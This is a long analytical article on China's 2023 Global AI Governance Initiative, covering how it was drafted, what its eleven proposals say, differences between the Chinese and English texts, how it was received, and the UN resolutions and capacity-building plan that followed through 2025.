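# China's Global AI Governance Initiative: origins, content and aftermath

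## How the Initiative came about and who wrote it

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement of principles on artificial intelligence (AI) that Xi Jinping, China's president, announced in Beijing on 18 October 2023. It consists of three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals about what AI should serve, how states should treat one another over it, and where they should make international rules for it. China addresses the proposals to all countries and invites companies, research institutes and individuals to help. The Initiative is a non-binding statement by one government, with no deadlines, penalties or other signatories. The official English text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), introduces the proposals with the words "we would like to suggest the following".

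### The forum and the other "global initiatives"

Xi made the announcement at the third Belt and Road Forum for International Cooperation, a summit that China hosts for its partners in the Belt and Road Initiative. That programme, which Xi proposed in 2013, builds and finances railways, ports, power plants and communications networks abroad. In his keynote speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), Xi said that more than 150 countries and over 30 international organizations had signed cooperation documents under it.

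Only two sentences of the speech were about AI. Xi listed eight steps that China would take for its partners, and AI came at the end of the fifth, on science and technology, after promises of more joint laboratories and short research stays for young scientists. He said China would put forward a global initiative on AI governance at the forum and was ready to talk with other countries about the "sound, orderly and secure" development of AI. He did not describe the initiative's proposals, which China published separately.

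The choice of audience probably mattered more than the two sentences. Most Belt and Road partners are developing countries, and few had any part in the rule-making under way among rich states. Kong (2025), in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, describes this as a regular method, in which China attends the global AI summits and also uses its own platforms, such as the Belt and Road, to form a consensus.

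On the day of the speech, in the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs linked the text to three broader programmes of Xi's: the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative. Xi launched them between 2021 and 2023 as Chinese offers to the whole world. The Chinese scholar Zhang Dongdong explains them as covering economy, security and culture in turn, in a 2024 article on what they mean for AI, *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The three global initiatives and a new approach to the global governance of AI"). The link is more than ceremonial in the case of security. China asks states in the AI text to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a formula that Zhang Dongdong also uses for what the three programmes require. (The Global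 Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in September 2025, is a general programme and should not be confused with the AI text.)

### Chinese statements before October 2023

China's government had wanted to help write AI rules for some years. In its national AI plan of 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to "actively participate in global governance of AI". *Shaping AI's Future*, an academic article from before the Initiative, treats that promise as part of a longer shift in foreign policy. Under Deng Xiaoping and his successors, China kept a low profile and avoided claiming leadership. After the financial crisis of 2008, and more clearly once Xi took power in 2012, it began to seek influence over international rules. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had settled their norms decades earlier and were hard to reshape. AI had almost no international rules yet,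 so a state that moved early could hope to set some. The article gives a cautious assessment of China's chances, because geopolitical rivalry and liberal democratic values left China little room in the bodies then forming.

China issued position papers on AI before the Initiative. In December 2021 the Foreign Ministry published one on military AI, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The state news agency Xinhua (2022) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a second, on AI ethics, in Geneva on 16 November 2022. He submitted it at a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons.

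Much of the Initiative's wording comes from this second paper. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) calls on governments to give priority to ethics, set up norms and accountability mechanisms, clarify the "responsibilities and power boundaries" of those who work with AI, protect the rights of all groups, and respond promptly to ethical concerns at home and abroad. The Initiative's eighth proposal lists the same items in the same order and inserts two more from the paper's next sentence. The Initiative's references to "agile governance", management by tiers and categories, and the demand that AI always stay under human control also appear in the 2022 paper.

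Near the end of the paper, China also made a political complaint, urging governments to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The United States had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China 40 days earlier. Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, picks out this line and the paper's call for regulation suited to "national conditions" in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In his view, most of the rest could have come from an American organization, and these were the two points that would become central to China's strategy.

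Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, raised both points at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. According to the United Nations record, he set out five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. He wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and each country to be free to build a system of governance that fits its own conditions. He also said that "certain developed countries", in pursuit of technological hegemony, build "exclusive small clubs" and obstruct the progress of others. China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, printed the same remark in the singular, as "a certain developed country". This may only be a difference in translation, since Chinese nouns do not mark number, but the singular plainly points to the United States, and Huang reads the passage as a reply to the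 American chip controls.

Zhang also told the Council that in the February 2023 concept paper on the Global Security Initiative, China had offered to promote an international mechanism on AI, open to all, and a framework of standards based on broad consensus. The Global AI Governance Initiative included both ideas that October, the first as support for discussing an AI institution within the United Nations.

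The closest match is a passage from a speech Xi gave on 23 August 2023 in Johannesburg, at a summit of BRICS, then a group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In his *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2023), he said the five had agreed to launch an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. He called on them to exchange information, cooperate on technology, fend off risks together and develop widely accepted standards, to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". Eight weeks later, the third paragraph of the Initiative repeated this call nearly word for word, but addressed it to all countries instead of the BRICS members. The wording of the Foreign Ministry's Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, makes the repetition explicit. Its paragraph begins 我们重申, "we reiterate", where the official English has "We call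 on".

Little in the Initiative was new. Compared with the earlier statements, it mainly added a separate principle of national sovereignty, a call to share AI under open-source terms, and an explicit objection to disrupting the AI supply chain.

### Why October 2023

The supply chain in question begins with the advanced chips that developers need in large numbers to train and run the strongest AI models. US law applies to most of the companies that design or make them. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture high-end chips. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, one day before Xi's speech. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A new "performance density" threshold covered chips designed to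 stay under the old limits, and companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever in the world their subsidiaries bought the chips. The Bureau also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its trade blacklist. It said advanced chips and the AI built on them could speed up Chinese military planning, logistics and weapons development.

The Initiative was probably not a response to the tightening of US chip export controls on 17 October. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* noted that the two were only a day apart, and a text of eleven proposals, most of them assembled from older documents, is unlikely to have been written overnight. The Initiative objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" without naming the United States or chips, and Chinese diplomats had been making the same complaint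 since November 2022. The controls as a whole are a much more likely motive than the October tightening.

Other governments were also writing rules that autumn. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies that does not include China, had begun its Hiroshima process on AI earlier in the year under Japan's chairmanship. Britain was preparing the first global summit on AI safety for the start of November and had invited China to at least part of it. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, and the UN Secretary-General was putting together an advisory body. China had ample notice of the British and G7 plans, because the British chair had announced the summit and Japan's minister had spoken of the Hiroshima process at the Security Council meeting in July, shortly before Zhang spoke.

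Huang calls the timing "striking" and thinks it helped China set the tone two weeks before the British summit. That effect is plausible, but the case that China intended it is weaker. The forum had its own reason to meet in 2023, the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road, and no official is on record as choosing the date with the British summit in mind. The timing did mean that China went into the summit with a published position.

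Huang thinks China wanted both to win favour among developing countries as a champion of equal access and to push back against American limits on its chips and most advanced AI. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees a wider ambition, arguing that China gained influence for years by exporting networks and technical standards and is now trying to recast global norms and institutions around state control. Basu's evidence comes from Chinese diplomacy in 2024 and 2025, so it applies to the 2023 Initiative only by extension. The evidence that the chip limits were a motive in 2023 is stronger, because Chinese officials repeatedly objected to them in public.

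### Who wrote it

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know who drafted the text. No public account names a drafter, a working group or a lead agency, and the evidence covers only which agencies released and promoted it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, published the Initiative on 18 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Ministry of Commerce reposted the English version nine days later and credited the Cyberspace Administration's website. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls the Cyberspace Administration the country's lead AI regulator. The Foreign Ministry explained the Initiative to the press within hours of Xi's speech and put the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on its English site on 20 October.

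It is reasonable to infer from these roles that the two wrote it together. Much of the wording comes from foreign policy speeches and a paper the diplomats had submitted in Geneva, which suggests that they were involved. The proposals on risk testing, data protection and sorting AI systems by tier suggest the regulator was too, since these are part of its regular work. But the reused sentences prove only that the drafters had the older documents, and an agency can publish a text it did not write. Other ministries may also have contributed, as an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helped present the Initiative that November.

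Later practice is consistent with a division of labour between the Cyberspace Administration and the Foreign Ministry. According to AI Safety in China, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical framework on AI safety at a Cyberspace Administration forum in September 2024, as part of carrying out the Initiative. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the Initiative abroad, and by July 2026 it had a dedicated official for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo (*Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

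### From the speech to the November briefing

China next took the text to the United Nations. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang Jun sent the full English version to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked him to circulate it. The UN did so on 30 October, as General Assembly document A/78/565. Zhang had filed it under five agenda items, including technology for sustainable development, information security, cybercrime and, more surprisingly, the treaty banning biological weapons, a subject the Initiative does not mention. Circulation put the text in the Assembly's records but did not amount to approval, because member states neither debated it at that point nor voted on it.

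Chinese diplomats kept promoting the Initiative after the British summit. Zheng Zeguang, the ambassador in London, argued for it in The Times on 11 November, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). On 24 November officials briefed Chinese and foreign journalists in Beijing, including reporters from American, British, Japanese, Russian and Singaporean media. The China Public Diplomacy Association, which is formally non-governmental but works under the Foreign Ministry's direction, hosted the event. *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, described the event as unusual because China rarely uses such a platform to explain its AI policy to the foreign press. It speculated that agencies now had to show results in amplifying China's voice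 on the subject.

Gao Lin, who headed the Cyberspace Administration's bureau for coordinating cybersecurity, gave the bluntest defence of the Initiative there. He said everyone was talking about governing AI together, but "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" He treated access to technology as a condition of cooperation on rules, so a country that blocks another's supply of AI components would have no standing to ask for its help in managing the risks. The argument is effective in bargaining, above all with countries that have little AI of their own. But it is doubtful as a general rule, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties while Washington and its allies embargoed exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

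*AI's ethical governance emphasized* (Jiang, 2023), an English-language China Daily report on the briefing, covered Gao's remarks on sovereignty, disinformation and terrorism but not those on the supply chain. Liu Bochao of the industry ministry, who also spoke, was more conciliatory. Xi and US President Joe Biden had met earlier that month and agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, and Liu promised that his ministry would look for ways to cooperate. Two days after the briefing, the American and British cybersecurity agencies published guidelines for building secure AI systems, prepared with 21 agencies and ministries from other countries. Geopolitechs remarked that China, "not surprisingly", had no part in them.

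## What the eleven proposals say

In the Initiative's opening paragraphs, China describes AI as a source of "huge opportunities" and "unpredictable risks", and asks states to give development and security equal weight. The proposals that follow have no numbers or headings, and most are two or three sentences long. In several places, the Chinese text from the Cyberspace Administration of China has a condition or an adverb that the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lacks. The Chinese sentences also often have no grammatical subject, and the translators supplied "we", so it can be unclear who is supposed to act.

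Two of the proposals, on people-centered development and AI for good, mainly set general purposes. The others place demands on developers, states and international bodies, and several apply to more than one of these groups.

### "People-centered" and "for good"

China first calls for a people-centered approach to AI (*yi ren wei ben*, 以人为本), with the goal of "increasing the wellbeing of humanity". It adds two conditions that are easy to misread: "ensuring social security" and "respecting the rights and interests of humanity".

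"Social security" here translates *shehui anquan* (社会安全), the safety of society, which includes public order. Chinese has a different term, *shehui baozhang*, for the welfare system of pensions and benefits. A government could therefore cite this condition as a reason to restrict an AI system.

"Rights and interests of humanity" translates *renlei quanyi* (人类权益). The Initiative does not use *renquan* (人权), the Chinese term for human rights. *Quanyi* is broader because it covers interests as well as rights, and here they belong to humankind rather than to each person. This distinction is easily lost in translation. A rough English version of the essays by Lang, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance") at one point translates the phrase simply as "human rights". Even *renquan* would not have made the meaning much clearer. According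 to *Human Rights*, Malin Oud's dictionary entry for the Decoding China Project, China puts stability, subsistence and economic development ahead of civil and political rights and treats human rights as a country's internal affair.

The meaning of "people-centered" is disputed. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, traces it to *minben*, the ancient Chinese idea that the state should serve the people. In his account, the modern principle also draws on Western debates on human rights, so developers should both protect individual rights and aim at the common good. But Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding China Dictionary*, note that the phrase has been a Communist Party slogan since the early 2000s. They argue that Chinese officials use it in a way that blurs the distinctions between the individual, the people and the nation, and puts social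 goals above personal liberty.

The wording of the first proposal fits the critics' reading better, because every interest it names belongs to humanity, society or civilization. But the later proposals on privacy and discrimination give Lu some support, because they protect interests that only individuals have.

The third proposal covers AI for good (*zhineng xiangshan*, 智能向善) and gives two standards for judging what is good. The first is international law. The Chinese text is slightly firmer here, because it calls for compliance with applicable law, while the English calls only for "respect". The second is "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom".

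"Common values" is China's alternative to "universal values", a phrase the Party rejects. Oud writes that a 2013 notice from the Party's central leadership, known as Document 9, listed the promotion of universal values among seven perils. If freedom is a universal value, outsiders can hold every government to the same standard, whereas if it is a common value in the Chinese sense, each government decides what it requires at home. In *Decoding China's Political Discourse and Foreign Policy Narratives*, Oud and Katja Drinhausen point out that a 2021 Chinese white paper presented the country as a "democracy that works". A government that defines democracy this way can sign up to all six values without changing anything.

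### Demands on developers

The most technical demands are on "R&D entities". They should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the authenticity and accuracy of data, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". They should also build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

In the same proposal, China calls for testing based on risk levels and for "tiered and category-based management". Regulators would sort AI systems by kind and by how much harm they could do, and treat the riskier ones more strictly. China does not name the levels, assign any system to one, or say who would do the testing. When Huang quoted the phrase about tiers in ChinaTalk, the newsletter's editor inserted "whatever that means!" The proposal also calls for "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules quickly as the technology changes.

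The risk levels would be hard to agree on. Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the same objective risk may not feel like a challenge to a country with strong security capabilities, while a weaker country sees it as a threat. Countries would have to decide whose vulnerability an international scale should measure.

Developers should also avoid bias based on "ethnicities, beliefs, nationalities, genders, etc." at every stage from data collection to use. Political opinion is not on the list, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes it. On privacy, China opposes theft, leaking and "other illegal collection and use of personal information". The word "illegal" makes the protection depend on each country's law, so a government that collects data under its own security legislation would not breach the proposal. Bandurski and colleagues explain that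 China's law is aimed mostly at companies, and that the state keeps wide powers to monitor people for security reasons.

The Initiative leaves out several safeguards from China's 2022 ethics paper. In that paper, the Chinese government asked for transparency as well as explainability, and wanted developers to avoid the premature use of technologies with serious consequences. It also wanted governments to set up emergency and compensation measures and guarantee the public's right to know about AI and take part meaningfully. China may only have wanted a short text, and it did not withdraw the older paper. Still, anyone relying on the Initiative alone has fewer standards to hold a developer to.

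### Demands on states

China asks anyone supplying AI products and services to another country to respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. The Chinese text also asks suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of the other country's law (接受他国法律管辖), a duty the English text omits. This duty matters for enforcement because, without it, a supplier could promise to follow a country's rules and still refuse to answer to its courts or regulators.

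The initiative next opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation" and intervening in other countries' affairs. The Chinese version opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) for these purposes. That wording is aimed at technologically stronger states, above all the United States, whereas the English could apply to any user of AI.

On military AI, the Initiative asks all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude", but it proposes no ban or limit on any weapon. China's UN ambassador had gone further three months earlier, at a Security Council briefing on AI, when he called on the international community to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur" (Zhang, 2023). The Initiative's only specific demand about dangerous users is that states work together against misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists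 and transnational criminal groups.

The proposal on equal rights is the most political. It calls for all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", to have an equal right to develop and use AI. The right belongs to states, and "social system" is diplomatic language for a country's political and economic order. China also opposes exclusive groups and the disruption of the AI supply chain, which is aimed at measures such as the US chip controls. The Chinese version uses the adverb "maliciously" (恶意) twice, once for obstructing other countries' AI development and once for cutting the supply chain. The English version omits it both times and so condemns obstruction of any kind. Under the Chinese wording, a state could restrict exports and say that it acted without malice, which would help China if it wanted controls of its own.

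The remaining demands are more routine. States should gradually improve their laws, set up ethics reviews for science and technology, and define the responsibilities of those who work with AI. They should also develop technology for governing AI, including AI tools that guard against AI risks.

### Demands on international bodies

China wants international rules to be made gradually and by consensus, with wide participation and "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". It welcomes companies and civil organizations to the discussion. Consensus protects small states from having rules imposed on them, but it also lets any participant block a rule. If governments must also fully respect existing differences, they can probably agree only on fairly general standards.

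In the last proposal, China asks for a greater voice for developing countries, help for them in closing the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it, and "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", but it specifies no funding or timetable. It also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", without committing to create one. China says the institution would coordinate "major issues" of development, security and governance, but not what powers it would have, who its members would be or whether it could inspect anyone.

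### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

*Anquan* (安全) occurs six times in the Chinese text. The translators rendered it as "security" or "secure" every time, and the English version never mentions AI safety. English-speaking specialists treat safety and security as different fields. Safety concerns preventing accidents and harmful behaviour by the system itself, while security concerns attackers or threats to the state. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) explain in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that Xi's use of *anquan* covers both, including national security.

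Huang noticed that "safety" had appeared in earlier Chinese statements and suggested that the change might mark a move towards more pragmatic policy concerns. The evidence for this is weak. In the 2022 paper, the Chinese government wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable", but it also wrote of "AI security" and "algorithm security", so official usage was already mixed. The call for "more secure" AI also repeats Xi's BRICS speech, whose English version already used "secure", so the translators may simply have reused the word. Foreign readers could still easily miss that the Chinese word also covers the accidents and loss of control that worry AI safety researchers.

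### What an AI system should aim at

The Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI development as a whole should serve the wellbeing of humanity, that every system should remain under human control, and that systems should have properties that make them easier to check, such as explainability and traceability. It does not say what a particular system should do when the people it affects want different things.

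The demand for human control (人类控制) could mean control by human beings in general or by humankind. A model that obeys its developer against its user's wishes is under human control, and so is one that obeys a government against its citizens' wishes. The six common values do not resolve such cases either, because China does not rank them or give a procedure for weighing, for example, freedom against peace.

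The same gap exists for compliance. A developer could not tell from the Initiative how explainable a model must be, or what evidence would show that people can control it. Quan Yan, of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, supports the Initiative but says its success depends on verification. She argues that countries cannot take governance further without ways to check one another's algorithms and hardware. Lu considers the looseness a strength, because a non-binding framework that sets only a minimum lets each country adapt it and is more likely to break the deadlock in negotiations. That is a fair defence of the text as an opening offer, but it does not help a developer who has to choose between two instructions.

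### An illustration: filtering political criticism

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company supplies a language model to a foreign government, which plans to offer it to the public. National law forbids criticism of the country's leaders, and the government wants the model to refuse any request for it.

The government could rely first on the sovereignty proposal, which requires the supplier to "strictly abide by" local law and, in the Chinese version, to accept local jurisdiction. It could add that the filter protects *shehui anquan*, the safety of society, and that the Initiative calls for full respect for differences in national policy. If the supplier insisted on an unfiltered model, officials might accuse it of intervening in their "social order".

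An employee who wanted the company to refuse could point to democracy and freedom among the common values, and to the "rights and interests of humanity". The employee could also cite international law if the country had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. (China has not ratified it, as the Decoding China Project notes.) Another possible ground is the objection to manipulating public opinion, though its scope differs between the English and Chinese versions. In English, manipulation is a separate item in a list, so the objection seems to cover a government that manipulates its own citizens. The Chinese sentence reads more like a sequence, in which a country uses a technological advantage to sway opinion, thereby interferes in other countries' affairs, and so harms their sovereignty. On that reading, the objection covers manipulation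 by a foreign power but not a government's filtering of speech at home.

The demand for traceability would give the employee a little more, because it means the company should build the filter so that someone can review it. But China does not require anyone to tell users the filter exists or to give them a way to contest it.

The government has the stronger argument because it can cite a specific duty of the supplier, while the employee can cite mostly general values. But the government's position depends on a law requiring the filter. If an official merely asked for it, the sovereignty proposal would not oblige the company to agree. And if the model arrived with a filter protecting China's leaders, the foreign government could cite the same proposal against the supplier. This is a realistic possibility, because Chinese rules quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains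 Lessons For AI's Future* (2024) say AI services must "adhere to the correct political direction".

The Jamestown article, which is hostile to Beijing throughout, presents the sovereignty proposal as an extension of "cyber sovereignty", China's doctrine that every state may choose its own model of internet regulation. It predicts more censorship and surveillance abroad as a result, and cites a finding that nearly half of China's exports of facial recognition AI go to autocracies or weak democracies. That figure is about a different technology and does not show that the Initiative caused any sale. But nothing in the sovereignty proposal would prevent a government from buying such tools.

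### Early readings

Huang's column of October 2023, one of the first close readings in English, was fairly hopeful. He thought the risk levels, the testing and the demand for trustworthy systems were close to what Britain and the United States were proposing, and that more concrete language of this kind could make cooperation easier. He also saw China defending its sovereignty and its access to chips. He recommended that democracies work with China on shared dangers without being naive about its motives.

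The text supports both halves of this reading, though the overlap is mostly in vocabulary. In it, China does not single out the most capable models for special testing or describe any test result that should stop a release. Huang himself gives a reason to be cautious about shared language. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have ruled out China's own practices.

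Chinese scholars focused mainly on unequal access. Lu argues that developing countries are marginal in AI rule-making because their AI industries are behind, which leaves them little motive to take part, and because rich countries monopolize the forums. He lists Western groupings that he considers exclusive, including the AUKUS defence pact and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. He thinks the Initiative addresses both problems by offering assistance and demanding equal rules. Quan adds that companies keep the profits of AI while society bears much of the risk. She says a common charter will lack support and have little practical meaning if most of the world has no part in writing it. The industry analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that countries lagging behind should help set the rules "instead of being spectators".

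The diagnosis is largely right, whatever China's motives. Huang, too, thought that democracies should give developing countries a voice. The remedy is weaker, because an equal right to develop AI does not supply chips, electricity or engineers, and China promised no particular amount of any of them in the text. China's motives were also not purely altruistic. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that many Chinese experts recommended turning to the Global South because the West had not been a willing partner, and that overcoming limits on computing power was a practical goal of China's diplomacy. Fei Yanying and Zhao Kai, of Dalian University of Technology, call the Initiative an important step in raising China's "discourse power" in AI, meaning its ability to set the terms of debate, as well as a defence of developing countries' interests.

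### The open-source proposal and Hugging Face

The most pointed early criticism was about open source, the practice of publishing software or AI models for others to use and modify. China called on the world to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" while its internet users could not reach Hugging Face, a major American platform for sharing open models. ChinaTalk's editor found the proposal "particularly awkward" for this reason.

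The timing supports the charge. *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, a ChinaTalk article by the anonymous contributor L-Squared, came out on 18 October 2023, the day of Xi's announcement. It reported that users had trouble using Hugging Face in May, that service then resumed, and that the site had been unavailable without a virtual private network (VPN) since at least 12 September. Two days later, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China* (Matsakis, 2023) quoted a company spokesperson as saying there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now". Rest of World (2024) later reported that measurements from GFWeb, a system that tracks Chinese censorship, dated the first block to 7 May.

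The reason is less certain. L-Squared and Matsakis both suggest the cause was China's rules on generative AI, because Hugging Face offered models that had not been registered in China. Those rules took effect on 15 August, so they may explain the block in September but cannot alone explain one in May. A Beijing engineer who spent weeks investigating concluded that the Cyberspace Administration was responsible, but no official confirmed this. If he was right, the agency that published the call for open source was also blocking one of the main channels for open-source AI.

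China has a partial defence, because the Chinese text only "encourages" (鼓励) countries to open-source AI technology, and the English version adds the words "available to the public". A state can also favour open models and still object to one foreign website. L-Squared thinks the government did want open-source infrastructure, as long as it was Chinese. Researchers at companies and universities could often use a VPN legally, while independent programmers and beginners were the most likely to lose access. Alibaba's platform ModelScope offered a domestic alternative, but it had just over 1,000 models at the end of July, against more than 200,000 on Hugging Face. Chinese developers, including the start-up DeepSeek, went on to publish strong open models for the rest of the world.

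So the charge of inconsistency is justified on access inside China, especially when judged by the English wording. It is much weaker if it means that China was insincere about sharing its own models.

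## From principles to United Nations resolutions and an action plan, 2023 to 2025

Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, China argued for it at the British AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that China pursued "a people-centred approach", on the condition of "ensuring social security". The passage, quoted in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), comes almost word for word from the first proposal. The delegation also asked for developing countries to have more representation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

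China then joined the summit's declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, among them the United States, India and Brazil, plus the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and said that the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe. Neither statement appears in the Initiative. China also accepted a reference to the protection of human rights, a term the Initiative does not use.

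Other passages were closer to Chinese positions. The signatories allowed for classifying risks according to "national circumstances" and welcomed help for developing countries with AI. They also made non-binding commitments to shared research, risk-based national policies and another meeting in 2024.

In the same week, the Cyberspace Administration began applying the Initiative at home. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that Gao Lin wanted the Initiative to guide the work of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In September 2024, the committee issued its AI Safety Governance Framework to carry out the Initiative. The framework separates risks in the technology itself, such as flawed models or data, from risks in how people use it. This adds some detail to the Initiative's loose call for tiers and categories, although the framework is guidance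 without legal force.

### Two General Assembly resolutions in 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among its 123 co-sponsors. China's own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), number 78/311, followed that summer.

China submitted the draft on 25 June with 27 other states, nearly all of them developing countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Cuba, Iran and Syria. None was Western. By 1 July, when the UN General Assembly adopted the text without a vote, another 115 countries had signed on, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Russia. The UN record therefore lists 143 of the 193 member states as sponsors, counting China. India is not among them. The Assembly changed nothing of substance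 in the draft, so China had probably settled the wording with the Americans and others before submitting it.

The resolution carries forward the Initiative's last proposal, on helping developing countries. The Assembly encourages richer states to provide money, training, joint laboratories and technology "on mutually agreed terms", but does not require them to. It also asks the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on developing countries' difficulties.

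The Assembly adopted several of China's other points only in a weaker form. China had claimed an equal *right* to develop and use AI, while the Assembly referred to equal *opportunities*. China's objection to unilateral coercive measures became a general concern about "actions inconsistent with international law". The Assembly supported a central role for the UN in development cooperation, which is much narrower than AI governance, and did not mention a new institution. It also added respect for intellectual property, a warning that open models carry risks as well as benefits, and repeated references to human rights. It explicitly excluded military AI.

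Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty. The resolution does not use the word "sovereignty", and its closest wording is a recurring phrase about national needs, policies and priorities.

China's new UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and called the two resolutions complementary. He said China had proposed its resolution because the gap in AI between North and South was widening and because it wanted to underline the UN's central role as the most representative forum. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* also reports that, on the day of adoption, Fu criticized a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said it did not foster the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" that the resolution called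 for. The United States had sponsored the same text and presumably did not think this phrase applied to its proposal. Consensus was possible partly because the wording did not settle the dispute over export and investment controls.

### Declarations and training courses

On 4 July 2024, three days after the United Nations adopted the resolution without a vote, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued its own declaration. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) covers development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. It speaks for an unnamed "we" and lists no signatory states, so it is weaker evidence of international support than the resolution.

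The English text of the Initiative says AI should be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the declaration lists the aims as "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The declaration translates the same Chinese formula differently, and China's later English documents also often use "safety" for *anquan*.

China ran a first workshop on AI capacity-building with the UN in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024 (SHEITC, *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai*, 2024). Nearly 40 countries took part. Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All on 25 September, at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia.

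The Capacity-Building Plan is an offer by China and needed no other state's agreement. *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024) summarises it as ten actions towards five goals, which cover infrastructure, industrial uses, skills, data and safety. The full text, reproduced in the blog post *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025), is more specific than the Initiative about the help on offer. China would build joint laboratories, develop language data, and share its methods for testing and certifying AI. China also supported interoperable frameworks for assessing risk "under the framework of the U.N.", whereas the Initiative did not specify who should run such a system.

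Most of the actions begin with the words "China is ready to", and only one has both a number and a date: ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, counted two seminars between the resolution and May 2025, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. Progress is hard to follow because other Chinese ministries may have run courses that he did not count.

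### Did the Group of Friends table the resolution?

In the same September speech, Wang proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Groups of friends at the UN are informal coalitions of states that promote a shared cause and have no binding power.

This group did not yet exist when China tabled the July resolution, although Basu writes that the group, comprising eighty countries and UN entities, tabled it. The United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024) dates that meeting to 3 December, five months after the Assembly adopted the resolution. A People's Daily article, *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development* (He, 2024), calls the meeting the group's official establishment. The mistake is understandable, because Fu Cong said in May 2025 that China had tabled the resolution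 "together with the core group", and Zambia, which now co-chairs the Group of Friends with China, was one of the resolution's original 28 sponsors.

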